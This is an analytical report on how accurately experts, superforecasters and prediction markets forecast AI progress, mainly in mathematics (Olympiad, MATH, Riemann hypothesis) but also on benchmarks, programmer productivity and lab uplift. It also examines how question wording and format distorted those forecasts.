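Soares's reply depends on how similar finding better AI algorithms is to proving theorems. In his favour, someone can test an algorithm by running it, much as Lean checks a proof. But an experiment with a large model takes far more computing power than checking a proof, so fast progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee fast progress in finding better algorithms.

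### Which mathematics suits AI

If some problems are easier for AI than for people, forecasters would do better if they knew in advance which ones. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) tried to identify the kinds of problem that suit AI, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One of the ten results concerned a Ramsey theory question about how many points you need before colouring the lines between them in k colours must produce a triangle of a single colour. Gowers had worked on that problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

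He began by observing that AI's most famous results so far had nearly all been examples or counterexamples, such as those for the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) likewise sorted the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. This might suggest that AI is good at finding objects and bad at proving general statements.

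Gowers found this unsatisfactory because the line between finding an object and proving a theorem is blurred. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, he showed that there exists a number beyond which the statement always holds, so one could say that he found an object, though nobody calls his theorem an example. Mathematicians also search for objects in the middle of ordinary proofs, such as when they look for a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction. So an AI system that was good only at finding objects would be useful almost everywhere in mathematics.

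Gowers proposed instead that AI's advantages are wide knowledge of existing techniques and enough speed to make many failed attempts. It should then do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. People would keep an advantage, for now, on problems that require digging deeper and deeper until a surprising idea emerges.

Gowers's evidence was how experts reacted. They were often amazed at first, then decided on closer inspection that the approach was not very new and that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it. Gowers acknowledged that this was not a scientific test. Experts may also find any solution less surprising once they have read it. Gowers was less sure that the theory explained the many counterexamples, because people look for them in several ways, only some of which involve trying one idea after another.

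Other specialists agree that AI's ability is uneven. In Physics World, Thomas Bloom, who helped create the benchmark of open Erdős conjectures, said that AI seemed to do much better at some types of mathematics than others. François Charton of Axiom Math singled out its skill at finding similar problems and proofs in the literature.

If Gowers is right, the age of a problem is weaker evidence of its difficulty for AI than many forecasters assumed. A problem may have gone unsolved for a century because it needs a deep new idea, or because the few hundred people able to work on it never happened to combine the right known techniques. Only problems that need a deep new idea should hold AI up for long.

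The Riemann hypothesis looked like that kind of problem, but it was proved about three months after Gowers wrote. The proof establishes a general statement about infinitely many zeros, whereas the earlier results were mostly examples and counterexamples. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compared it to Move 37, a move that Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and that no expert had expected. The work partly fits Gowers's division of labour, since Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied the step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Gowers had warned that his analysis might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August 2026.

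## Was mathematics different from other fields?

Forecasters underestimated AI on most tests, though their largest error on a test score was in mathematics. They also overestimated it on a few tests and in two experiments that measured how much AI helps people with practical work.

The table lists 18 forecasts made between 2021 and 2025. A positive signed error again means that forecasters underestimated progress, so the error is forecast minus outcome for dates and for the hydrogen price, where a lower figure means more progress. The last column shows whether a program can mark an AI system's answers, which lets developers train a system on such tasks by trial and error. If forecasters expected too little of AI in general, their errors should be positive in every field. If mathematics were the exception, the errors elsewhere should be small and fall on both sides of zero.

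| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Can a program mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind crowd | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points | Yes |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point | Yes |
| Olympiad gold medal | AI specialists, 2022 tournament | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years | No |
| Exam questions (MMLU), June 2022 | Hypermind crowd | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points | Yes |
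| Video recognition, June 2022 | Hypermind crowd | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points | Yes |
| Recognising altered images, June 2022 | Hypermind crowd | 70.4% | 66.6% | −4 points | Yes |
| Matching the best team on a virology test | Biologists and generalist forecasters | After 2030 | April 2025 | At least 5 years | Yes |
| Hard programming problems, 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points | Yes |
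| Hacking tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | 20 points | Yes |
| Computer use (OSWorld), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | Yes |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | −7 points | Yes |
| Machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | No |
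| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 points | No |
| Novices who finish laboratory tasks with AI's help | Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | 27% | 5.2% | −22 points | No |
| Time that AI saves experienced programmers | Machine-learning experts | 38% | −19% | −57 points | No |
| Price of green hydrogen per kilogram, 2024 | Climate specialists, 2022 tournament | $3.50 | $7.50 | −$4.00 | Not about AI |
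| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | Climate specialists, 2022 tournament | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | −0.59 million tonnes | Not about AI |

All three mathematical errors are positive. Of the other fifteen, eight are positive and seven are negative, so neither simple explanation fits.

### Other tests of AI

The crowd in Steinhardt's 2021 contest underestimated what systems could learn to do and slightly overestimated how reliably they would handle images altered to fool them.

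The AI Digest survey for 2025 allows a better comparison because one group forecast five benchmarks for the same date. The benchmarks started from different levels, so errors in percentage points can mislead. Dividing the actual rise by the predicted rise puts the results on one scale, where 1 is a perfect forecast and anything higher is an underestimate.

Respondents expected the record on hacking tasks, which started at 35%, to rise by 27 points. It rose by 47, about 1.7 times as much as expected. The same ratio was about 1.4 for computer use, 1.1 for machine-learning engineering, 1.0 for FrontierMath and 0.8 for software repair. So mathematics was among the best-forecast subjects in 2025, even if that was partly luck. In the 2021 contest, the ratio for MATH was about 7.5.

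Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents. On hacking, some said the tasks looked hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. On software repair, respondents reasoned that companies optimise their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start moving. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. All the models it had tested together solved only 87% of the problems, just under the 88% that respondents expected from a single system.

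The programming row comes from the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. The outcome is GPT-5.2's score on the hardest problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the 19-point error amounts to about three problems and is less striking than it looks.

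### Money and public opinion

The AI Digest respondents expected faster progress than most people, but they still forecast only about half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's actual combined annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year). Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. By the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

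Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose only from about 0.45% to 0.6%. Some had thought job losses and safety fears would alarm people. Epoch AI suspects that many just picked a small round number.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they didn't expect all technology to move slowly. The climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, less than half the actual price. They also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Superforecasters were closer, predicting $4.50 per kilogram for hydrogen and 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removed,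 but were still much too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

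This suggests one reason superforecasters did worse than specialists on AI. They expected less change than the specialists on hydrogen, carbon capture and all four AI tests, which made them more accurate on the first two and less accurate on the AI tests. Expecting little change works well on most questions that forecasters practise on, but it leads to large errors in a field that moves fast.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

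Two studies of virology had opposite results. In the first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The experts thought this ability mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. They expected that to take at least five years, but AI had already reached it or was within months of doing so. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates,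 mostly in biology or medicine. They knew what made the questions hard for a virologist, but they couldn't infer from this how soon a language model would answer them correctly.

The second study compared forecasts with an experiment in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. The novices had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from summer 2025, some of which lacked their usual biosecurity safeguards.

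In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecaster, out of 77, expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
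|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also expected too much of novices without AI, which accounts for about five of the 22 points of error in the AI group. The rest came from overestimating how much AI would help. Virologists were furthest off and superforecasters closest, the reverse of the usual order in forecasts of AI benchmarks. The groups were small, but they kept the same order in more than three-quarters of simulated resamplings of the forecasters.

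After seeing the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the experiment in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious given how quickly the technology had just improved on the written test, and no repeat has yet shown whether they are too cautious.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had argued that AI wouldn't give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI counts them as wrong, but the Active Site experiment supports their argument, at least for models from mid-2025.

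### Programmers who thought they were faster

The largest overestimate in the table comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

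The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists, who predicted 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts from leading companies and universities, who predicted 38%. The experts had a detailed description of the experiment and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Before adjustment, the difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues used the programmers' own estimates to correct for the AI group's slightly harder tasks.

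The programmers' estimates for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6). They misjudged only AI's contribution, and still did after the experiment, when they thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Screen recordings of some tasks showed that they spent less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

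Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: too much faith in AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warned against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later models.

### METR's later measurements

Later evidence suggests that the experts may have been mistaken mainly about timing. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten programmers who had returned from the first study took 18% less time, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. The returning group's range ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so the machine-learning experts' forecast for early 2025 lies at the 38% end of it.

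METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were weak evidence of how much more.

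Survey estimates are higher. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. They recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first experiment was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the experiment covered different people, but METR has good reason to distrust such recollections, since the programmers in the experiment had misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group.

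The estimates for AI companies are also large and uncertain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the volume of code at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there, but noted that colleagues disagreed. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

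The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of people holding back tasks by giving everyone the same task, making a program that trains AI models run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, achieved in eight hours. Because the experiment compares two models, it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

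### Do checkable tasks explain the pattern?

Forecasters also underestimated AI on hacking, exam questions and virology, so a task being mathematical is a poor explanation for the pattern in the table. Whether a program can mark the answers may explain it better. Nine of the 11 forecasts about tasks that a program can mark were too low, compared with two of the five other forecasts about AI.

The most useful evidence comes from fields where forecasters predicted both AI's test performance and its usefulness in practical work. In virology, they expected AI to do well on a written test years later than it did, but greatly overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. In programming, they underestimated AI's performance on LiveCodeBench Pro and greatly overestimated how much time it would save people on large, mature projects. Both forecasts in each pair are about the same field, so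 the difficulty of biology or programming can't explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

Becker and colleagues saw the same division within single tasks. In early tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation and tests and broke the project's style rules. A project's reviewers require documentation, tests and correct style, whereas many benchmarks check only whether the code works. Epoch AI likewise notes that RE-Bench tasks are unusually clean, with quick feedback, and that real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

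The division persisted in late 2026. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, though two of them lead Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark scores.

Mathematics would then differ from other fields in how much of the work can be checked automatically. In biology or software, a test with fixed answers covers only a small part of the job. Lean can check even a research result in mathematics, so developers can train systems on something close to the real work, and success on a test should carry over to that work more than it does in other fields. Lean cannot check which questions are worth asking, however.

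Several cases don't fit:

- A program can mark both software repair and altered images, but forecasters overestimated progress on both. For software repair, respondents knew that companies were training for the benchmark and had allowed for it, perhaps too generously. For altered images, automatic marking was clearly not enough to produce fast progress.
- No program marked the 2025 Olympiad proofs, and forecasters were years too late. Training on checkable problems may have helped, but the companies published too little about their methods to settle this.
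- Revenue isn't a task at all, and forecasters underestimated it by nearly half. Customers were evidently paying for something, whatever the experiments with programmers and novices had found.

Another difference is that the two experiments measured people using AI, while the benchmarks measured AI alone. People may have been slow to learn when to trust the tools, in which case the forecasters overrated the users and not the models. Both experiments used models from the first half or summer of 2025, so they can't show whether a limit is lasting or temporary.

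There are also very few cases. If the 16 forecasts about AI were independent and automatic marking made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as nine of 11 against two of five would still occur about 14% of the time. But seven of the forecasts come from one survey and four from one contest, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies. The sample is also skewed, because organisers prefer questions that are easy to settle, and those tend to be about benchmark scores.

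None of the 18 forecasts concerns how much AI speeds up working mathematicians, the counterpart of what METR's experiment measured for programmers. If checkability is the right explanation, forecasts of that speedup made in 2022 or 2025 should have been less pessimistic than the forecasts of test scores, and perhaps too optimistic.

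## How much of the error came from the way questions were asked?

In 2022 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and at every occupation by 2164. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 104 years apart, which suggests that the wording of the questions affected the answers. Question design also accounts for part of the error in forecasts about mathematics, and in one case for all of it, but in several cases correcting for it makes the forecasters look worse.

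### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked the other half how likely it would be after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were describing the same kind of curve, so their answers should have agreed on average. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task 17 years away, while the second group put it 34 years away.

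In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in a separate survey of 296 AI researchers, most of whom answered in 2019. People who named years gave timelines 57% shorter. Respondents who had studied in Asia also seemed to expect human-level AI much sooner than those who had studied in North America, but once the analysis included question wording, that was the only clear predictor of a person's answer.

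Nobody has a good explanation for why the two wordings produce different forecasts. One guess is that people who see "10, 20 and 50 years" treat those numbers as the natural scale and start with low probabilities, while people asked when there will be an even chance pick a round number of years that feels neither soon nor remote. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

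The averaging hides the results for the mathematical milestones, but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists their median answers separately.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 15, 35, 55 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 10, 50, 90 | 5%, 20%, 40% |

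For the Putnam competition, respondents gave even odds at 35 years under one wording and 50 under the other. AI matched the best contestants after nine years, so the forecasts were 26 and 41 years too late, and wording accounts for the 15-year difference. For theorems, respondents gave even odds at 50 years under one wording, but under the other they put the chance at only 40% after 50 years. The earliest reasonable date for that milestone is ten years after the survey.

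The low end of the answers was less inaccurate. People who named years gave the theorem milestone a 10% chance within ten years, and people who named probabilities gave it 5%. Both groups thought what happened was unlikely, though the first gave it twice the probability.

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for machines that do every task better than people was 24 years, while respondents asked to name years gave 17. If the same ratio held in mathematics, a rough correction would cut the forecast for publishable theorems from 22 years to about 16, and the forecast for a famous open problem from 27 years to about 19, when each actually took about three.

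### Every task or every occupation

In all three surveys, Grace and colleagues found a gap between the answers to the task question and the occupation question. It was 77 years in 2016 (2061 against 2138), 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023 (2047 against 2116). In the raw 2016 answers, the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task better than people within twenty years, but only a 0.01% chance of doing every occupation better.

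The occupation question came after several others. Respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Answering these questions may have made them picture the obstacles in more detail. They may also have imagined physical work, or considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason.

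When respondents in 2023 named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences and health care. The category covers programmers and AI researchers as well as mathematicians, so some respondents were probably thinking of their own job.

The mathematical milestones were tasks, so the occupation wording can't have made those forecasts later. AI Impacts points out that a question about the job of mathematics researcher should have produced a later date than one about proving theorems. If the organisers had asked when machines would replace mathematicians, the error would probably have been larger, assuming the question could be settled.

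Readers of the surveys mostly saw the earlier date, 2047, which came from the question about tasks. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a median of 2073. Given how fast AI has since progressed, the commonly quoted 2047 makes the experts' forecasts look better than the later dates do.

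Adamczewski also concedes that expert opinion on the subject may be unstable or simply undefined. Zhang and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They defined human-level AI as machines beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 survey required every task. The looser definition should have produced an earlier date, yet their respondents' forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 from the 2016 answers analysed the same way. The surveys were three years apart, so the comparison isn't clean, but respondents seem to have reacted more to the form of the question than to its content.

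### What counted as a gold medal

Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal also differed in what the machine had to do. The IMO Grand Challenge, whose terms Christiano and Yudkowsky relaxed for their bet, had the strictest rules. It required an open-source system, released before the contest, that received the problems in Lean and answered in Lean. Manifold's market for the 2025 contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, imposed the human time limits and banned internet access, but allowed unlimited computing power and accepted proofs in Lean or ordinary prose. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month.

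The gold medals of July 2025 therefore settled two versions of the question differently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind met Manifold's conditions. They did not meet the Grand Challenge's, because their systems were unreleased and wrote proofs in prose. A forecast of "no gold by 2025" was correct under the Grand Challenge's rules, even though Christiano lost his bet over the same results.

Some of the disagreement between markets before the contest may have come from differences in their rules. One Manifold trader noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% when Manifold was at about 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source winner. If that were the whole explanation, traders would have thought a gold-winning system had about a 43% chance of being open source (30 divided by 70). That seems high, because the two companies closest to gold did not release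 their best models. Some of the gap was probably disagreement about whether an AI would win gold at all.

How many years can the rules account for?

- **Time limits.** AlphaProof broke them in 2024, but it also finished a point short of gold, so dropping them would not have produced a medal that year.
- **Formal proofs.** Harmonic solved the same five problems in Lean in July 2025, so requiring Lean would not have moved the date.
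- **Official grading.** Only Google DeepMind's proofs had it, so insisting on it would have delayed the medal by two days.
- **Open release.** DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download, reached a gold-level score on the 2026 paper, so this rule costs about a year.

A question that combined Lean with open release might have taken somewhat longer to resolve. But the superforecasters' median was 2035, so an extra year or two would explain only a small part of their error.

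### Calculators

The MATH benchmark had a similar problem with tools. By August 2023 GPT-4 had solved 84.3% of the problems when it could write and run its own programs, while the record without such help was 69.6%. The answer to a question about the top score would have differed by almost 15 points depending on whether the question allowed programs.

Steinhardt's contest assumed no calculator, but not every question about the benchmark made this clear. One forecaster found nothing in the text of a Metaculus question that ruled out GPT-4's result, then learned that the calculator ban was in a comment from early 2022. There were good reasons for the ban. The students who tried the problems in 2021 had worked without calculators, as do AMC and AIME contestants. Every AIME answer is also a whole number below 1,000, so a program can often try all of them, and the test then measures whether a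 model can write a short script.

The ban made forecasters look more accurate. In August 2021 they expected a score of 31% by June 2024, which was at least 39 points too low with the ban and would have been at least 53 points too low without it.

### What the forecasting form allowed

Hypermind's form limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Lifland wrote a note at the time asking why the cap was so low, and later estimated a 40% chance that it had mattered for the MMLU exam questions. Without it, Lifland's 90% interval might have included the result.

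A higher cap on width would have done little for MATH, where Lifland had not reached the existing cap. Suppose a forecaster centred a symmetrical bell curve on 12.7%, the crowd's forecast for June 2022. To put Minerva's 50.3% at the 95th percentile, the curve would need a standard deviation of about 23 points, and then 29% of it would lie below zero. The forecasters needed a lopsided curve, with most of its weight near the current record and a long tail above it. Metaculus lets people build one by adding several curves together, and Lifland thought this option would have led to more weight on high scores. That would have reduced the penalty for the miss but not moved the median.

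The closing date mattered more, because Google announced Minerva the same day. Question design can completely explain only one miss in the record, the one in June 2022. Organisers could have avoided the problem by asking when the score would pass 50% instead of what it would be on a fixed day. The crowd would have answered about June 2025, three years late, and one day more or less would have made no difference.

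Metaculus has asked a yes-or-no question and a date question about almost the same event. In January 2025, its crowd gave a 58% chance that somebody would solve another Millennium Prize Problem before 2028. That November, 61 people forecast the date of the next solution. Their median was September 2031, and they gave only a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028, which implies a chance below 25% before 2028. Ten months without a solution should have lowered the 58%, but only to about 46% if the chance of a solution were the same every day.

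Different people answered the questions, and the detailed rules may have differed too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to format. Still, the yes-or-no crowd was much more accurate, since a solution came in September 2026.

Forecasts for the same event could differ widely even on the same site. The Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis was April 2044. Four months later, 21 forecasters on a Metaculus page that asked about all six remaining Millennium problems together had a median of December 2059. Perhaps P versus NP, forecast for 2072 on the same page, made every problem on the list look remote. A reader could have quoted either date as the view of Metaculus.

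### Old forecasts in a new median

The median Metaculus shows today includes forecasts from people who last looked at the question months ago. The site gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The clearest sign of neglect is in the forecasts of when an AI system will solve a Millennium problem unaided. In November 2025, the median forecast among 20 forecasters was June 2035. By June 2026, an AI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, yet the median among 17 forecasters was six months later, December 2035. Anyone who had followed the news is very unlikely to have thought AI was further from the goal. More likely, hardly anyone was revising their forecast, and the median of this very small group shifted because a few people left.

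As Mowshowitz acknowledges, the 2035 median for the Riemann hypothesis, given days before the proof, has the same weakness. Market prices provide a check, because traders can profit from correcting a stale price. In June 2026, Coinrithm listed a Manifold price of 41.9% for AI settling the hypothesis before 2035, which puts even odds some time after that year. The Metaculus median was then still in the 2040s, which suggests that it lagged by several years.

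The live forecasts were still far too slow. If the chance of a proof were the same every day, that market's 41.9% over eight and a half years would mean about 3% for the rest of 2026. In March, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* also stood at 3%, though it covered only one company and had 38 traders. Stale entries can therefore explain some of the nine years between 2035 and 2026, perhaps several, but not why people who were paying attention thought a proof in 2026 so unlikely.

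### A percentage of whom?

In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's organisers described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. They reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one, although the experts had answered a different question.

A blogger who writes as titotal, following up a complaint by another forum member, Yarrow Bouchard, untangled three questions that the organisers had run together:

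- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the report implied that the experts had answered this.
- How likely is it that the panel, looking back in 2030, will choose "rapid" as the best description? A footnote described the question this way.
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030? This is what the experts saw.

Even a forecaster who reasons perfectly should answer the questions differently. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it is not. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. For the third question, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, 49 of whom would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 13 if it was not. The organisers penalised the square of the error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average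 of the two figures, a little over a third of the panel. If they had penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would have been close to the lower figure.

Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its three scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell which of the three questions the other panelists answered.

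The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its text to state that the average expert expects "23% of LEAP panelists" to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which future arrived, so a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored when a direct forecast can't. It also argued that the design separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert expects of colleagues. The institute added that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. titotal would have asked for the direct probability first and then added questions that can be scored. That seems the better design, because a single number cannot show both what a person believes and how far they trust the panel.

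Correcting for the error makes the experts' underestimate of AI look worse. On titotal's numbers, a forecaster who answered 23% was expecting 13 votes out of 57, the figure for a future without rapid progress. Taken literally, that answer means the forecaster thought rapid progress almost impossible. Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which Bouchard thought very unlikely by 2030. Such an optimistic starting point may have raised all the answers. Neither problem affects the panel's forecasts about mathematics, because those questions asked directly for scores and probabilities.

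### Which questions people ask, and which answers they remember

Researchers build benchmarks that current systems fail, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Scores start low, so a forecast slightly above the current record can be far too low but only slightly too high. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, for example, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most six points too high, since a record cannot fall, but up to 87 points too low. Errors measured in points will therefore lean towards underestimates even if forecasters are right about the median. It is fairer to count how many forecasts were too low, or to measure the errors in years, than to average their sizes in points.

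A second bias is that people remember wrong forecasts better than right ones. They still quote Christiano's 8% for an Olympiad gold, but rarely mention that Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025, and were right.

Looking only at lists of questions fixed before the outcomes were known avoids choosing questions because the forecasts failed. Forecasters did well on some of these lists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research mostly accurate. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that the experts had been fairly good at predicting which areas would advance fastest, though neither mathematical milestone had been reached by then. But the 2022 tournament's organisers reported results for all four AI benchmark questions that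 they could settle by 2025, and both groups of forecasters had given low probabilities to most of those results. The two mathematical milestones from 2016 were on a list of 32, and this comparison includes them because of their subject, not because the forecasts failed.

### What is left

The table takes the main misses in mathematics and gives forecasters the benefit of every correction that helps them.

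| Forecast | Error as first stated | Removed by the correction | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, 2016 survey | 25 years | Nothing, since both wordings alone give later dates | 25 years |
| Publishable theorems, 2016 survey | At most 33 years | Nothing, for the same reason | At most 33 years |
| Publishable theorems, 2023 survey | At most 19 years | About 6 years, for wording | At most 13 years |
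| Famous open problem, 2023 survey | 24 years | About 8 years, for wording | 16 years |
| MATH score, June 2022 | 38 points | All of it, for the closing date | None |
| MATH score, June 2025 | At least 43 points | Nothing | At least 43 points |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 10 years | About 1 year, for open release | 9 years |
| Olympiad gold, AI specialists | 5 years | About 1 year, for open release | 4 years |
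| Riemann hypothesis, Metaculus, November 2026 | 9 years | Perhaps several years, for stale entries | Less than 9 years, but not close to zero |

Accounting for how the questions were asked removes only the June 2022 miss on MATH. The table leaves out the panel's forecast for the Millennium problems because the prize rules require a two-year wait, so the forecast may still turn out to be right.

The way questions were asked explains least of the error in the 2016 survey's two mathematical dates, the four-year forecast for MATH and the superforecasters' date for the Olympiad. All four came from lists fixed in advance, and no change of wording, rules or format brings any of them close to what happened. The error in the Riemann forecast is less certain, because its size depends on how many people had stopped updating their predictions, and nobody outside Metaculus can count them.

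## How far should this record change trust in expert timelines?

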